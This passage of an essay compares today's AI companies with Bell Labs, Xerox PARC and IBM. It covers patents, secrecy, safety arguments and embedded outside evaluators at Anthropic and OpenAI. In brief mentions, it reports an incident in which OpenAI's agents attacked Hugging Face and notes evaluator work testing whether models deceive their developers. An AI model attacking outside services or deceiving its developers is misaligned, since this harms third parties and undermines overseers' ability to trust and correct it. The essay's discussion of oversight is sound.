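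In September a panel that included John Squires, the new director of the American patent office (USPTO), reversed the decision about abstract ideas. The panel reasoned that the method improved how the model worked, for example by reducing the storage it needed. The USPTO then added the case to its manual for examiners, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that the office now treats machine-learning inventions more favourably than it had in years. But the panel left the rejection for obviousness in place, and the appeals court can still take a stricter view.

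Training methods are therefore easier to patent now than software was in the 1970s, when Mike Blasgen's team at IBM assumed that it couldn't patent its database work at all. The invented method would have a fair chance of a patent today, but applying would reveal the company's secret, because the patent office normally publishes an application even if it later refuses the patent. Competitors would then have exact instructions, and the company would have to find out which of them had used the method.

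### Did Google repeat PARC's mistake?

Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* gives the common view that Google invented the technology behind ChatGPT, seemingly made too little of it, and was surprised when a competitor did better. Google is easy to compare with Xerox, which owned PARC, because both companies were rich from an older business, were slow to sell what their researchers had built, and lost those researchers. Advisor Perspectives (2023) says it was not unusual for Google to publish the transformer, because technology companies often share new methods to get feedback, attract talent and build a community.

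The strongest objection to comparing Google with Xerox PARC is that Google used its invention and then recovered from a late start. Xataka On notes that Google put BERT, a language model based on the transformer, into its search engine in 2019, and that it quickly built competitive products after ChatGPT appeared. Google had the money, computing power and customers to catch up, whereas Xerox never became a major maker of personal computers. The resemblance to PARC is therefore close for the five years after 2017 but poor after that.

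The story also gives only weak support for publishing less. PARC published relatively little and IBM hid the 801, yet both lost their lead, mainly because they were slow to sell what they had developed. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it might have gained a year or two over OpenAI, but the eight researchers who knew the method best could still have left.

### Are AI companies the new Bell Labs?

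Quartz lists Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the Trump administration among the many who want to build a new Bell Labs. The essay *The Next Bell Labs* argues that computing power could take the place of AT&T's monopoly. Most models large enough for regulators to watch come from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which can run experiments that hardly anyone else can afford.

In *You don't have to tell them “labs”* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan objects that calling the three AI companies labs borrows the prestige and purity of Bell Labs, when all three have plainly become normal companies. He accepts that they have laboratories inside them. But Bell Labs was itself a laboratory inside a telephone company, AT&T, so the mixture of science and business doesn't invalidate the comparison.

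Competition weakens the comparison between Bell Labs and AI companies. AT&T's customers had nowhere else to go, while an OpenAI customer can switch to Anthropic or Google within days. Computing power lets an AI company do research that universities can't, but it doesn't protect the company from two or three competitors with just as much.

Konwinski, a computer scientist who helped found the software company Databricks, likens today's AI companies to the telecommunications and computing companies that were powerful before the internet, and argues that nothing guaranteed the open network that followed. He also complains that universities can hardly use the most advanced AI systems, even though those systems build on university research. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports similar worries about concentrated power and the loss of talent among researchers who met in San Francisco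 in the summer of 2026.

In the 1950s and 1970s the US government responded to market power by forcing companies to share their patents. There is less sign of that now. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that large technology companies are using their existing market power to exclude competitors from AI, a familiar antitrust complaint. But the main American case so far concerned search. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and the next year ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The order didn't require Google to license AI patents or publish research.

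The threat of antitrust action seems to have pushed IBM towards disclosure, but even a serious threat might not do the same to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic hold so few patents that holding fewer would hardly reduce their antitrust risk. If their power rests on computing capacity and unpublished methods, a decree like those of 1956, which opened patents to other companies, would take very little from them.

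### Does safety justify secrecy?

The older laboratories seldom kept results secret because they were dangerous, except in work on codes and military projects. AI companies argue that their results are different. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors. A clear example is the method for attacking cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026, which anyone with enough skill might use to read other people's messages.

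That argument works best when a specific result has an obvious victim, and the invented training method doesn't have one. The indirect case for withholding it is that cheaper training would let every developer, including careless ones, build stronger models sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. This may well be right, but it applies to almost any paper that makes AI better, so a company could use it to justify withholding nearly everything a competitor would want.

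Secrecy can also make people less safe. IBM kept quiet about an attack it knew of, and Ralph Merkle unknowingly built a function that was vulnerable to it. An AI company that hides a weakness in its own model may likewise leave others to repeat the mistake. This is the best reply to the safety argument for secrecy, and the companies partly accept it, since they publish a good deal of safety research.

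A harsher view is that AI companies cite safety to hide competitive motives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come close to this view. They write that the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI and presented themselves as more trustworthy, but that market incentives then turned their companies into the same kind of corporation, "zealously guarding future investor value". They discuss the companies as a whole and don't examine their publication rules.

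The companies can answer that they have stated the commercial motive openly, so they are not hiding it behind a cover story. OpenAI cited competition as a reason when it withheld GPT-4's design in 2023. Anthropic's October post gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for secrecy alongside misuse, with computing and training information as examples.

Safety and competition are both reasons to keep a training method secret, so most decisions can't settle this dispute. Cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions are more useful. DeepMind's scientists say that the company blocked papers showing that Gemini performs worse than its rivals. Such papers would endanger nobody, which counts against safety as the explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the attack on cryptography, even though publishing them would have brought great scientific credit and given little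 help to a competitor selling chatbots. Their decision supports the safety explanation, though the government's involvement also gave them a reason to be careful. Both motives are real, and their weight seems to differ by company and by subject.

### Assessors inside the company

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting people from independent organisations work inside the companies, see unpublished material and publish their conclusions. The older laboratories had no such arrangement. Bell Labs let Malcolm Beasley's committee examine its records in 2002, but only after a scandal and only to investigate one physicist's papers.

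Outside testers had mostly worked with finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, cites an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

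The companies also controlled what testers could publish. The non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Anthropic had similar power over a review of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing.

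On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms that gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It gave up its veto over their reports but kept a right to require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result, appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It told them that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation could reflect concern about a race to build dangerous AI or about market share.

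METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private claims that no ordinary paper would have shown. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference is small, but outsiders learned of it within three months, whereas historians took about 60 years to learn what Clarence Hickman's notebook recorded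 at Bell Labs.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their terms vary. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the publication rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. DeepMind's scientists say they have no such protection when they write about Gemini.

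Another rule bars Apollo from publishing what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most direct evidence of what goes on inside the company.

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements,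 and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits most fully. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine, without payment, how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

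An assessor's report is a poor substitute for a scientific paper when outsiders want to check the work. Other scientists can try to repeat a published experiment, as laboratories did with Schön's, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis without the evidence the company removed. The assessors also depend on the company's continued consent, because no law gives them a right of access. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones Apollo considers most important to examine.
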